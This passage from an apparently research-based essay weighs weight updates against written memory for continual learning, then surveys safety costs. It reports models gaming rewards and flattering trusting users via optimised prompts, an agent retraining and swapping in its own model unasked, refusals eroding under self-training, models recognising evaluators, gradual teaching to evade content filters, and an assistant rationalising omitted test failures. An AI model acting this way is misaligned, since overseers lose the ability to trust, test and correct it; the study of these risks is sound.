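GEPA, which optimises the prompt, scored highest on the changed facts, with 0.18 at the first stage and 0.24 at the third, although its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. This lead should be discounted somewhat, because GEPA optimised the prompt on a validation set that contained changed facts. GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, averaged 1.6 points above the original model. Its gain of 6.2 points at the second stage was the largest for any method that changes the weights, and it came without a loss on unchanged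 facts. The abstract's claim that online reinforcement learning adapts most effectively to changed knowledge is therefore reasonable only if both kinds of fact count or prompts are left out of the comparison.

SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, and it learned the new ones poorly. The choice of teacher may partly explain this. A teacher from the previous stage still gives the old answer, so training towards it works against the update. The original form of SDFT, which puts the new fact in the teacher's context, might do better.

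In an appendix, the researchers repeated the test without the many Wikipedia edits that only reformat a page or reorder a list, and they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. The damage to unchanged facts then largely disappeared. SFT and SDFT neither learned the new facts nor harmed the old ones, while GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on changed facts at the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the original model. With 50 facts, that gain of 0.05 is equivalent to two or three more correct answers. GRPO's score also dipped at the second stage, where it had made its largest gain on the original data. Reinforcement learning may well be better at replacing facts, but these results are weak evidence for it.

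### When the reward is mostly noise

The drawback of reinforcement learning appeared in the third test. The model read companies' annual reports (10-K filings) and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on the filings from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. The filings contain only a weak clue to the answer, and the original model scored about 50 per cent.

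GRPO's accuracy fell on both past and future years. To see why, suppose a report contains bad news, but the share price rises because the whole market does. The model makes eight attempts, of which three predict a rise and earn a reward of 1, while five predict a fall and earn 0. The average reward is 0.375 and the spread is 0.48, so with the usual formula for comparing attempts in a group, the scores are

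rise: (1 − 0.375) / 0.48 ≈ 1.3
fall: (0 − 0.375) / 0.48 ≈ −0.8

Training then makes the three lucky predictions more likely, along with whatever poor reasoning led to them. The luck would average out over a very large number of filings, but each stage had only about 500.

SDFT did better, with accuracy on future years rising to about 62 per cent, while Cartridges stayed between 55 and 58 per cent. The same pull towards earlier behaviour that made it hard for SDFT to replace a fact would also keep it from fitting noise. But its last future-year score can cover only the 50 test filings from 2020. Random guessing on 50 filings would score between 36 and 64 per cent about 95 times in 100, so this score alone doesn't show that SDFT learned to predict anything. In-Place TTT scored between 34.5 and 51.5 per cent and showed no sign of learning.

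The prompt-based methods also did poorly on future years. ACE fitted past years better than GEPA, but this didn't help it on later ones. GEPA filled its prompt with generic advice about financial analysis and never identified which sections of a filing were worth reading.

### Learning from a chain of actions

The last test is closest to deployment because each task depended on what the agent had done before. In a simulated Gmail account, for example, the agent had to create a label, rename it and then apply it to a particular email. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent, and fine-tuning raised that of the smaller Qwen3-8B from zero to 40.0 per cent. Both methods helped at every length, though success was close to zero for chains of ten steps.

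These results don't show which route is better, because the two methods started from different models and learned from very different amounts of experience. The playbook came from the agent's own work on 25 to 30 chains, with none held back for testing. The fine-tuned model learned three-step chains from 1,360 successful runs by a stronger teacher. A small company could easily collect the first kind of experience but not the second. This is the only one of the four tests in which both routes clearly improved performance on a sequence of realistic tasks, and it doesn't support the paper's claim that prompts are insufficient.

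### How much depends on tuning

*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) also finds that distillation preserves old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does. After learning several tasks in turn through supervised fine-tuning, a model scored 44.4 per cent on those tasks, and its score on general tests fell from 50.4 to 46.2. With on-policy distillation, the model scored 51.9 on the tasks and 51.3 on the general tests.

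But *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds that when developers choose settings partly to preserve old abilities, supervised fine-tuning forgets far less than earlier studies reported and is highly competitive with SDFT. Aiming only for the highest score on the new task can cause severe forgetting with either method. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* is open to this criticism, since its three-subject test carries forward whichever checkpoint does best on the current subject. A company running an automated fine-tuning loop could cheaply reduce this risk by choosing among its existing checkpoints based on their scores on both new and old tasks.

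### Using a fact in a new way

A system can remember information and still be unable to use it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its context or through fine-tuning. One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as the director of a made-up film. When the fine-tuning data always gave the name before the description, the model scored almost zero at picking the right name from the description. With the whole dataset in its context, it answered nearly every question correctly.

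Lampinen and colleagues also used nonsense words so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. After learning that "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to recognise that glon are less dangerous than femp. Learning from context beat fine-tuning here too, though by less, and did much better on simple syllogisms. The advantage shrank in a larger network of 110 invented categories with related properties. Fine-tuning alone managed some reversals there, perhaps because other facts in the network gave the model another way to reach the answer. When the test gave only one fact about a category, the larger group it belonged to, context helped very little.

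So training the codebase assistant on "the billing tests need the local database" may not help it answer an engineer who asks what will break if the local database goes down. It should be able to answer easily if that sentence is in its context.

Lampinen and colleagues also narrowed the gap by having a model read the training data in context before fine-tuning and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as one with the facts in its context, and in many cases better. This takes more computation during training, but the model no longer needs the facts in its context later. Learning from context had a limit, however, because the model confused facts when its context grew long. For the largest datasets, whose documents repeated some of the same facts, the researchers therefore gave it only an eighth of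 the documents.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) got a different result for a different kind of learning. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, they taught 18 open models artificial languages, each made of strings of symbols that followed a hidden grammar. The models saw up to 1,024 valid strings. The researchers then tested whether each model gave new valid strings a higher probability than slightly altered, invalid ones. Fine-tuning generally did better than in-context learning on this test, but the two did equally well when the test strings came from a related but different language.

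The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of learning. Lampinen and colleagues mostly tested whether a model could draw conclusions from explicitly stated facts, while Ghosh and colleagues tested whether it could pick up a pattern from many unexplained examples. The database lesson is an example of the first kind, and the engineers' taste in module design is closer to the second, where fine-tuning has the advantage.

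Ghosh and colleagues also found that larger models were better at learning from context but not from fine-tuning. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for larger ones. If it does, a comparison on Qwen3-8B will understate how well a leading model learns from context. This possibility is the main reason not to apply the eight-method ranking to current products.

### Leading models on longer streams

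Two benchmarks test much stronger models, but only with fixed weights. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six tasks, each a sequence of related problems with a hidden structure to discover. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. The database is reorganised halfway through, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

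To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system both with its accumulated experience and with a fresh start on every problem. If the average scores are r₁ and r₀, and the highest possible score is m, then

gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (m − r₀)

An assistant that completes 70 per cent of tasks with its experience and 40 per cent without it has a gain of 50 per cent. The best system in the benchmark had a gain of about 25 per cent.

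| Model | System | Gain (%) | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9 | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes rewritten at each step | 18.2 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2 | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1 | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6 | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6 | $62.80 |
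| GPT-5.4 | Notes rewritten at each step | 7.8 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history in context beats dedicated memory systems. The full history did get the top result and beat ACE, but Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4, and the margins of error are wide. The results are still worrying for people who expect written memory to be enough. Each task has only tens of problems, so the full history fits in the context window. The history of a long job would not fit, and an assistant would have to rely on notes, which usually did worse.

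The systems often held on to early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong. In a task about disease outbreaks, none of them found the pattern that experts had judged learnable. Results also varied widely by task. The top system improved clearly at sales forecasting but hardly at all on the codebase task. It may have failed to learn, or a fresh copy may have been able to find what it needed by rereading the code, which is how Amodei expects models to manage without a year's experience at a company.

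*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak et al., 2026) tested learning over a longer period by replaying real news from January to March 2026. Agents forecast the outcomes of 330 events, searched the articles available on each simulated day and revised their forecasts. GPT-5.5, the best of the five models, used over 12 million tokens in a run, so the program had to compact its context several times.

By the end, GPT-5.5's leading forecasts were right 24.8 per cent of the time, compared with 17.9 per cent when it got no new articles after the first day. But when the researchers asked it each question separately, one day before the outcome, and let it search everything published by then, it got 31.2 per cent right. Some of that difference comes from working on one question at a time. The rest suggests that months of accumulated forecasts and notes can make an agent's predictions worse.

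A second experiment supports this explanation. Goel and colleagues started each agent with the poor forecasts of the weakest model, Qwen3.6 Plus. Confident correct forecasts score 1, confident wrong ones score −1, and declining to forecast scores 0. Although the agents knew that their resolved forecasts were scoring below zero, none got back to zero by the end. Several had scored above zero when they began with their own forecasts. Agents also sometimes treated lessons in their own notes as established truth. The notes still helped overall, since all three models in a separate test did worse without memory.

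Neither benchmark includes a system that updates its weights, so the poor results for learning through context don't show whether fine-tuning would do better. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts updates to either context or weights as continual learning and covers a wider range of work, with 120 sequences of assignments from 89 professional roles. But each sequence has only five levels, and slow changes to the weights may need far more experience than that to improve performance.

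### An experiment that would test Byrnes's claim

Byrnes's claim concerns sciences wildly different from anything in a model's training data, and none of these tests includes one. The facts may be new, but models' training data includes a great deal about finance, biology, databases and politics. The artificial grammars are unfamiliar, but learning them doesn't require building one new theory on another. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) comes closer, although its subject, machine learning, also has a large literature. The paper gives an agent a series of research projects and measures how its saved experience affects later ones. In each project, the agent forms hypotheses, runs code and chooses a solution within a fixed budget.

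A better test would use a field with no literature at all. Researchers could generate a formal system with its own objects and rules, in which each of ten levels defines its concepts in terms of the level below. A program would check every proof. Before starting, the researchers would confirm that the model can solve almost nothing above the first level, and that people can learn the material. They would then give copies of one leading model the same problems in the same order, with equal total computation:

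| Group | Weights | Text available during the final test |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fixed | The model's own notes |
| B | Fixed | An expert's textbook on all ten levels |
| C | Trained on the model's own attempts | None |
| D | Trained on the same textbook | None |
| E | Trained on the model's own attempts | The model's own notes |

The final test would follow Byrnes's wording. A model would show understanding by solving new problems at each level. It would show that it could criticise the field by finding false theorems that the researchers had planted in a chapter, and that it could extend the field by defining useful concepts for an eleventh level and proving results about them.

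Byrnes's claim implies that group B will fail above some level, however good the textbook is. If group B reaches level eleven, he is wrong about fields that deep. If group B fails and group D succeeds with the same textbook, that would be strong evidence that the understanding has to enter the weights. Group D would need expanded training data like that of Lampinen and colleagues, or it might fail only because the textbook stated each fact in one direction. If group B succeeds and group A fails, the obstacle is writing good notes, which developers already know how to train models to do.

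If every group fails, the result would fit Byrnes's more pessimistic view that no form of continual learning will let language models build a new science. But a model that is too weak would also fail. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the test with each new generation of models and recording the highest level that group B reaches. If that level rises steadily, the models are probably limited by their ability rather than by their fixed weights.

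The design has two weaknesses. A generated system might be ordinary algebra under new names, which a model with fixed weights could translate back. If the model fails above the first level beforehand, this is less likely but still possible. The proof checker also gives groups C and E a clear reward to train on, and Byrnes objects to automated fine-tuning partly because a new science has no such objective. If those groups failed even with the checker, that would be strong evidence against the weights route, but their success wouldn't answer his objection.

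## Alignment costs of changing the weights after release

Most evidence about a released model's safety comes from tests of one checkpoint. Developers and outside evaluators find out what the model refuses to do and which dangerous tasks it can help with, and the results stay informative because users get the same weights. If the hardest kinds of learning require weight changes, as Byrnes argues, a deployed model will keep moving away from the tested version.

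### CodeBot in month six

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, to explain the problem. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. These findings would hold until the next version if the developer froze the weights. But CodeBot's weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so by month six they are using a model that nobody has evaluated.

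The essay describes several hypothetical kinds of drift. CodeBot might learn about exploits from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. Users might object to refusals, often sincerely, and updates that reward user satisfaction would then make CodeBot refuse less. CodeBot might also learn to recognise evaluators by their formal, systematic questions and behave more cautiously with them than with other users, which would make later tests misleading. If CodeBot keeps learning while it is tested, the tests become training data too, though a developer can prevent this by switching learning off beforehand.

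The drop in refusals is the easiest of these to believe, because a reward based on user satisfaction is enough to cause it. Cursor's loop uses roughly this kind of reward, and refusals presumably annoy its users too.

Unlike CodeBot's developer, Cursor tests each new checkpoint before deploying it, but Jackson and colleagues don't mention any safety tests. Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one can also miss a slow decline. Cursor's five-hour cycle allows about 876 updates in six months. If each update lowered the refusal rate by 0.05 percentage points, each comparison would probably miss the change, but the rate would fall by almost 44 points in total. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) recommends testing every retrained model against a frozen baseline, which would reveal the whole decline.

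Other assurances also depend on fixed weights. Chan's slides for *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026) give model cards and reinforcement learning from human feedback as examples of techniques built for static models. A model card is a developer's description of a model's abilities and limits, and CodeBot's would be out of date within months. Human feedback training shapes the behaviour of one checkpoint, and nothing guarantees that later updates will preserve that behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that the weights behind refusals are not isolated from those behind coding ability. If CodeBot caused harm after such updates, investigators would struggle to tell whether the original training, the later learning or both were responsible.

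### Training data that nobody chose

Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward cheating and add material that reinforces the behaviour it wants. After release, the model learns from whatever work customers assign. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests thinking of this later learning as another phase of training with a different objective, doing the job well. Because the developer no longer selects the data, it no longer controls how the model generalises.

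Many jobs reward conduct that no developer would train for on purpose. The essay compares this to how jobs change people. Lawyers and others who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, salespeople often get better at manipulation, and writers rewarded for engagement may stop caring whether what they write is true. The essay's arguable example in AI is the OpenClaw-RL experiment, in which a simulated student wanted homework that didn't look AI-generated. The resulting style changes were harmless, but the same reward would also favour more sophisticated ways of hiding cheating.

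Composer's broken tool calls are better evidence because they arose during ordinary coding work in a real product, but they don't show that Composer's values changed.

The essay also raises a more speculative concern about jobs that last for weeks. Success in such a job depends on distant outcomes, so training on it may favour models that choose actions by how well they serve a long-term goal. One commenter adds the possibility of wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward. The reply from the essay's side is that wireheading is less central because it could also happen in ordinary training, though continual learning makes it more likely.

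### From narrow training to broad misconduct

In experiments on emergent misalignment, narrow training produced misconduct in unrelated areas. This suggests that developers can't count on a bad habit a model learns in one job staying in that job.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When the researchers kept the insecure code but had the users request it for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The model seems to have learned from the deception as well as from the code. A version the group published in *Nature* in January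 2026 reports misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models.

A deployed assistant might end up with similar training data. Suppose engineers near a deadline keep accepting code that doesn't check its inputs. An automated fine-tuning loop would treat this code as a success, and nobody would have asked for the flaws. But most of a company's code would be sound, whereas all 6,000 examples in the main experiment were flawed. That experiment doesn't show how small a share of flawed examples would be enough to produce the same effect.

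Rewarding one behavior can change others in unexpected ways, even when nobody selects bad examples. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, mention a model that became more likely to talk about goblins after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational personality. Talk of goblins is harmless and easy to notice, but a slightly greater willingness to mislead users would be much harder to spot.

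### Traits in unrelated data

Filtering bad content out of the training data may not keep out every bad trait, because of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the fresh copy chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning. Misalignment could pass through numbers in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

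A simplified calculation shows why the shared starting point matters. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how much each output changes as each weight changes. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, one step of size η changes its weights by about ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

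Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

To a first approximation, then, imitation never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. Suppose a model's output on number sequences is w + v, its fondness for owls depends only on w, and both weights start at zero. The teacher's w then rises to 1. Training the student to match the teacher's higher output on number sequences raises both of the student's weights to one half, so the student acquires half of the teacher's fondness for owls from data about numbers.

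Traits pass most easily between models that share a starting point, as copies of one deployed model do. If one customer's copy has drifted and the vendor trains the shared model to imitate that copy's logs, the drift may spread to the shared model even if the vendor filters the logs by content. The risk is less clear for a loop like Cursor's, where the model learns mainly from rewards for its own attempts, because the owl experiment tested only imitation.

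### Knowledge that filters kept out

Some developers remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making biological weapons, from the data before pretraining. A user can still paste such material into the context window, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that a model with fixed weights could combine only a limited amount of it. A model that trains on what it reads could gradually learn the whole subject.

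The developer could also filter the deployment data, but this is harder than filtering a dataset that a customer uploads to a fine-tuning service, which can be checked all at once. Somebody teaching a deployed model can spread the material over many conversations, each of which looks innocent. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine an attacker who uses a sequence of harmless-looking chemistry lessons to shift what the model will refuse. A model could also learn about the newest safeguards and monitoring systems after release, even if its developer had kept descriptions of them out of the original training data. If the agent instead stores what it learns as written memory, a filter can at least check what it kept.

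How much weight updates add to the risk depends on how well models learn from context. If Amodei is right that reading can replace months of experience on the job, filtering already offers little protection against someone who puts the missing material in the context. People who think context can't support deep learning have more reason to worry about weight updates here.

### Agents that train themselves

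*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence, because it tested models that had trained on their own experience. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns by trying to solve them. In another, AgentGen, a model generates environments and planning tasks and trains an agent on them. Every model became less safe after this training, as measured by benchmarks that include harmful requests, requests for risky code and unsafe situations for agents.

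They also ran Absolute-Zero on two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models for 200 steps and measured the proportion of safe responses every 10 steps. The proportion fell gradually but clearly. The self-generated data contained no openly harmful material, so removing harmful text would not have prevented the decline.

SEAgent, a computer-use agent that generates harder tasks for itself based on its recent failures, also refused harmful or biased instructions and avoided phishing websites before training, but afterward it carried out such instructions and clicked on the websites. Shao and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting of risk awareness.

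These results support the prediction that refusals can erode without an attacker, but they are probably a poor guide to how fast this would happen in a commercial product. The Absolute-Zero models started from base versions without the usual training to act as a safe assistant, so they had less safety training to lose. None of the systems learned from paying customers' work, and none had a developer checking safety between updates. Shao and colleagues also found harm from accumulated memory, so keeping the weights fixed does not remove the problem.

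In these experiments, people decided to train the models. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) reports controlled experiments in which a coding agent, given a routine maintenance task, retrained a model without being told to. It then used the retrained model to replace the one behind both the application and its own future instances.

### Limits on drift and ways to undo it

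One remedy is to limit how far the model drifts from the checkpoint that evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes such drift bounds, with automatic re-evaluation whenever a model exceeds them. However, it is difficult to choose what to measure.

One candidate is the average KL divergence between the new model's answers and the old one's. Suppose one request in 100,000 asks for malware, and an update takes the model from refusing 99 per cent of these requests to complying with 99 per cent. If we count each answer simply as a refusal or as compliance, the divergence on these requests is

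0.99 ln(0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 4.5

Averaged over all requests, this adds only 0.000045. A complete reversal on the requests that matter most would barely count toward a limit on average drift, so the developer would also need to limit drift on a separate set of dangerous requests.

Limits on the weights themselves can also fail to prevent changes in behaviour. *In-Cell Learning*, which confines each weight to a narrow range, trained a model on six sets of facts in turn. By the end, the model retained 19.3 per cent of its recall of the first set, although only one of about 1.4 billion weights had left its permitted range. Gentler training kept every weight in range but taught the model less. A model that can forget most of a set of facts within such limits might also stop refusing some of the requests it was trained to refuse.

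When a model has drifted too far, the developer can reliably undo the drift by restoring an earlier checkpoint, but this also discards useful learning. If the model picks up a fault in week 3 and someone notices it in week 20, restoring the checkpoint from week 2 loses 18 weeks of useful learning. With written memory, the developer could delete the one bad note. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing a single lesson from the weights to brain surgery, and says nobody knows how to do it reliably. Removing an adapter is a useful compromise, though it also removes everything else the adapter learned. Detailed logs of what the model trained on would help the developer decide how far back to go.

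Preventing a bad update is better still. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes learning algorithms that hold back each update until a monitor has approved the output the model would learn from, and says this probably wouldn't reduce capability much. A monitor would probably catch malware, but it would have approved the numbers written by the model that loved owls, because they looked harmless.

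According to the same essay, AI companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public systems whose updates are unbounded and hard to read, especially if safer designs can do most office work. This prediction is less certain for open-source developers. If their unbounded agents became much more capable, companies might feel pressure to release similar ones.

### Repeating the character training

Developers use character training to give a model stable values and a consistent manner. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests repeating a little of this training during deployment, for example once a day before the developer releases the updated weights. It bases this schedule on Cursor's loop, although Jackson and colleagues don't describe any character training in that loop.

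The available evidence on repairing a model afterwards is discouraging. Shao and colleagues gave one of their self-trained models a short round of safety training, which raised its share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training. They tested only this lightweight training on a 7-billion-parameter model, so a larger effort might do better.

Mixing old material into each update may work better than repairing the damage later. When half of each new training set in *In-Cell Learning* came from earlier tasks, the model kept 84.8 per cent of its recall of the first set of facts, compared with 19.3 per cent without the mixing. But its average recall across all six sets was 31.0 per cent, compared with 61.2 per cent for a model that trained on everything at once. These tests measured recall of facts, and mixing may affect values differently. A model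 could also learn to behave well on prompts that resemble character training while the updates from its work keep rewarding other behaviour.

A developer could check for this by looking inside the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines that researchers have identified 50 internal features that implement refusal, and check after every batch of updates that all 50 still work. This would take less effort than testing a vast range of prompts, and might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods mostly describe a model at one moment, and researchers don't yet have mature ways to follow a feature through a million updates. An update might also leave the features intact but change which requests activate them.

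### Testing trajectories instead of snapshots

If the model keeps changing, evaluators could study how it changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that they should judge a continual learner by its behavioural trajectory, the path that its abilities and tendencies follow as it gains experience. They describe the system after turn t of session s by an internal state z, which includes its memories and weights. Its answer to an input x comes from the distribution

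p(· | zₛ,ₜ, x)

A frozen system's weights never change, so one set of tests applies to every later session. If a system keeps learning through changes to its weights, the same question can get a different answer six months later or from another customer's copy.

They propose that evaluators put the system through long simulated deployments before release. Some would follow scripts, including ones written by people trying to corrupt the system. Others would use simulated users who react to what it does, and in some the system would choose its own tasks. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch learning off, run ordinary safety tests and then continue the simulation. For CodeBot, the evaluators might simulate six months of use by impatient programmers and measure its refusals every week.

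The resulting records would also be used to train a monitor that predicts, from the system's current state and likely upcoming work, how the system's behaviour will change and how uncertain that prediction is. After release, a developer could pause learning when the monitor predicts problems or its predictions become too uncertain. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) argues for a similar shift in robotics, where a robot that partly chooses its own tasks also affects what it will learn next.

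Testing thoroughly after every update would be simpler than forecasting, and may be practical for one shared model. Cursor's five-hour cycle produces about five checkpoints a day. If a vendor updated separate weights for 1,000 customers that often, it would have about 4,800 checkpoints to test each day. Forecasting is therefore most useful when each customer has separate weights, but that is also when simulations are least likely to match what each customer does.

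Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that forecasts may fail for a more basic reason. Some systems are chaotic, so that tiny differences grow exponentially. If two copies of a model start a distance d₀ apart, then after n updates they are roughly

dₙ ≈ d₀ e^(λn)

apart, where λ is a positive number called the Lyapunov exponent. Take a hypothetical model with λ = 0.1 and an initial difference of 0.000001 that evaluators can't measure. The difference reaches 0.01 after about 92 updates, or 19 days on a five-hour cycle. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about five days.

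A system may also have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it tends to settle into and stay in. A thousand simulations might all settle into the same harmless pattern, and an unusual customer or an attacker could still push the deployed system into a different one. No number of simulations can rule out a second pattern. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that continual learners plausibly have both problems, and that only experiments on actual systems can show how serious they are.

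They hope that developers will choose designs that are easier to predict, such as contractive update rules, which shrink the differences between two copies. If each update shrank every difference by 10 per cent, forecasting would become much easier, but the difference between a copy that has learned about the billing database and one that hasn't would also halve in about seven updates. The model would forget what it had learned. A useful design would have to contract only in the directions that affect safety, and developers would need to know which those are.

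### Correcting faults quickly

Frequent weight updates also give developers a way to fix problems. If a model with fixed weights misbehaves in a new kind of situation, its developer can change its prompt or wait for the next release. A developer with a working fine-tuning loop could train the model on the right behaviour and deploy the correction within hours. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that this could be more robust than changing the prompt, but leaves open whether a method that teaches skills well will teach values equally well.

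This is how Cursor corrected Composer's habit of putting off risky edits. But if CodeBot became too willing to help with exploits, the users it helped would have no reason to complain, so its developer would have to look for the problem with safety tests.

A developer that updates a deployed model's weights quickly can distribute a bad update as quickly as a correction. To reduce this risk, the developer could limit a new checkpoint to a small group of users until the slower safety tests have finished.

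## Alignment costs of written memory

If a developer leaves the weights fixed, the checkpoint that evaluators tested is still the one in use months later. What the codebase assistant has learned since release is in its notes, skill files and documentation, which people can read. This is the main reason many safety researchers would prefer deployed systems to learn through text. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also favors text, though it describes ways text could be more dangerous.

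Caleb Biddulph, a safety researcher, thinks Claude Code already does crude but interpretable continual learning, and would like future agents to resemble it. Such an agent keeps its lasting memories in ordinary language and reasons in words when it uses them. It has to take an explicit action to save a memory, so every saved lesson appears in the log. Biddulph worries that developers could abandon this design without noticing what they had lost.

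Suppose the assistant writes a note in its memory file telling itself to skip security review on urgent fixes. An engineer can compare this week's file with last week's, find the new line, trace it to the session that produced it and delete it. If a dozen lines look wrong, the engineer can restore the older file. A filter can also check everything the assistant has retained for forbidden material, including material that somebody taught it a little at a time.

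Deleting a note from an assistant's memory doesn't undo everything that followed from it. The assistant may have written other notes assuming the first was correct, and may already have merged code that nobody reviewed.

### Turning rewards into written instructions

Notes usually record facts and advice, while prompt optimization tries to put into words the kind of strategy a model would otherwise learn through reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, use GEPA, a search method also used in Fast-Slow Training. After a model attempts some tasks, a second model reads the attempts and their rewards, then rewrites the first model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each request. If cheating earns a higher reward, the second model has to write the cheat into the prompt.

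Biddulph and Carroll tested this in three settings with deliberately exploitable rewards. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint. In the second, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas. Saved memories showed whether each user tended to trust AI advice, and the reward favoured agreeing with those who did. In the third, a model built chains of linked words and criticised its own work, and admitting a flaw could lower its grade.

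A large majority of the prompts that caused frequent cheating described it. One prompt from the second setting told the model to look through the user's memories, then debunk the suspicions of sceptical users and confirm those of trusting users. Models trained with reinforcement learning cheated at similar rates but mentioned it less consistently in their chain of thought, and they very rarely mentioned sorting users by how trusting they were. The comparison favours prompts somewhat, because Biddulph and Carroll chose settings in which a model could cheat without reasoning about it first. But prompts also have the advantage over a chain of thought that people can read them before an unusual request arrives and can edit them.

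When a language model removed the cheating instructions from the prompts, cheating fell and performance on the real task generally improved. In a few cases, the remaining text still caused some cheating indirectly.

In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Some of that reward was for cheating, so the shortfall doesn't measure lost usefulness. Still, Biddulph and Carroll accept that some strategies may be hard to express in words. They narrowed the gap by showing the second model examples from a model trained with reinforcement learning, so the method can also be used to study what a model learns from that training. In *GEPA* (2025), prompt search outperformed reinforcement learning on some tasks.

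Reading the prompts can also reveal strategies nobody was looking for. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) prints its optimised prompts, which show that some agents had learned to predict the right decision from visible features of a task instead of relying on the channel the researchers had provided for requesting the information.

### Short edits with large effects

People can read an instruction and still not foresee its effects. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system in which a language model judged another model's explanations. One edit to the prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, because the explanations began to use vocabulary that the judge scored highly. Precision at identifying defects did not change, and only this separate measurement showed that the edit hadn't helped.

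Nor does a limit on the length of the text make an update bounded. Let p₀ be the original prompt and p the new one. The drift in behaviour is the average over requests x of

KL( π(· | p, x) ‖ π(· | p₀, x) )

and capping the number of words in p puts no useful cap on this quantity. A file of one line can be perfectly legible and still move the assistant a long way from the version that evaluators tested.

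Wahi gives a numerical example with five possible answers, in which the scorer greatly overrates a bad answer that the model already gives half the time. A limited adjustment, representing a change of prompt, raises the average score from 0.75 to 0.87 but lowers true quality from 0.31 to 0.04. The example is artificial, but it shows that a small change is enough to reduce quality sharply when the bad behaviour is already common.

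A prompt can be easy to read even when the search that produced it is hard to follow. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) ran the prompt optimizer GEPA on school mathematics, starting from a defective prompt, and accuracy fell from 23.81 to 13.50 per cent. The paper's own method labels each guess about what is wrong and tests the guesses separately. It reached 87.57 per cent from the same starting prompt.

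### Conclusions about goals

Until recently, anything a model concluded about its own aims disappeared when the chat ended. An agent with written memory can save such a conclusion, and later sessions can build on it.

One way such conclusions could change an agent's goals is value systematization, which *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses at length. Richard Ngo defines it as an agent coming to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His main example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions about lying, stealing and kindness, then decides that these things matter only because they affect total welfare. The new principle gives clear answers to questions the old intuitions didn't settle. Some of those answers are welcome, such as concern for animals, but an extreme version could recommend killing everyone to end suffering.

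The codebase assistant might start out aiming to be helpful and honest. An engineer asks it to describe a release as tested when one minor module has failed. The assistant decides that honesty matters because honesty helps the team make good decisions, so it doesn't need to report a failure that wouldn't change any decision. If it saves that as a principle, the next instance will apply it to a more serious failure.

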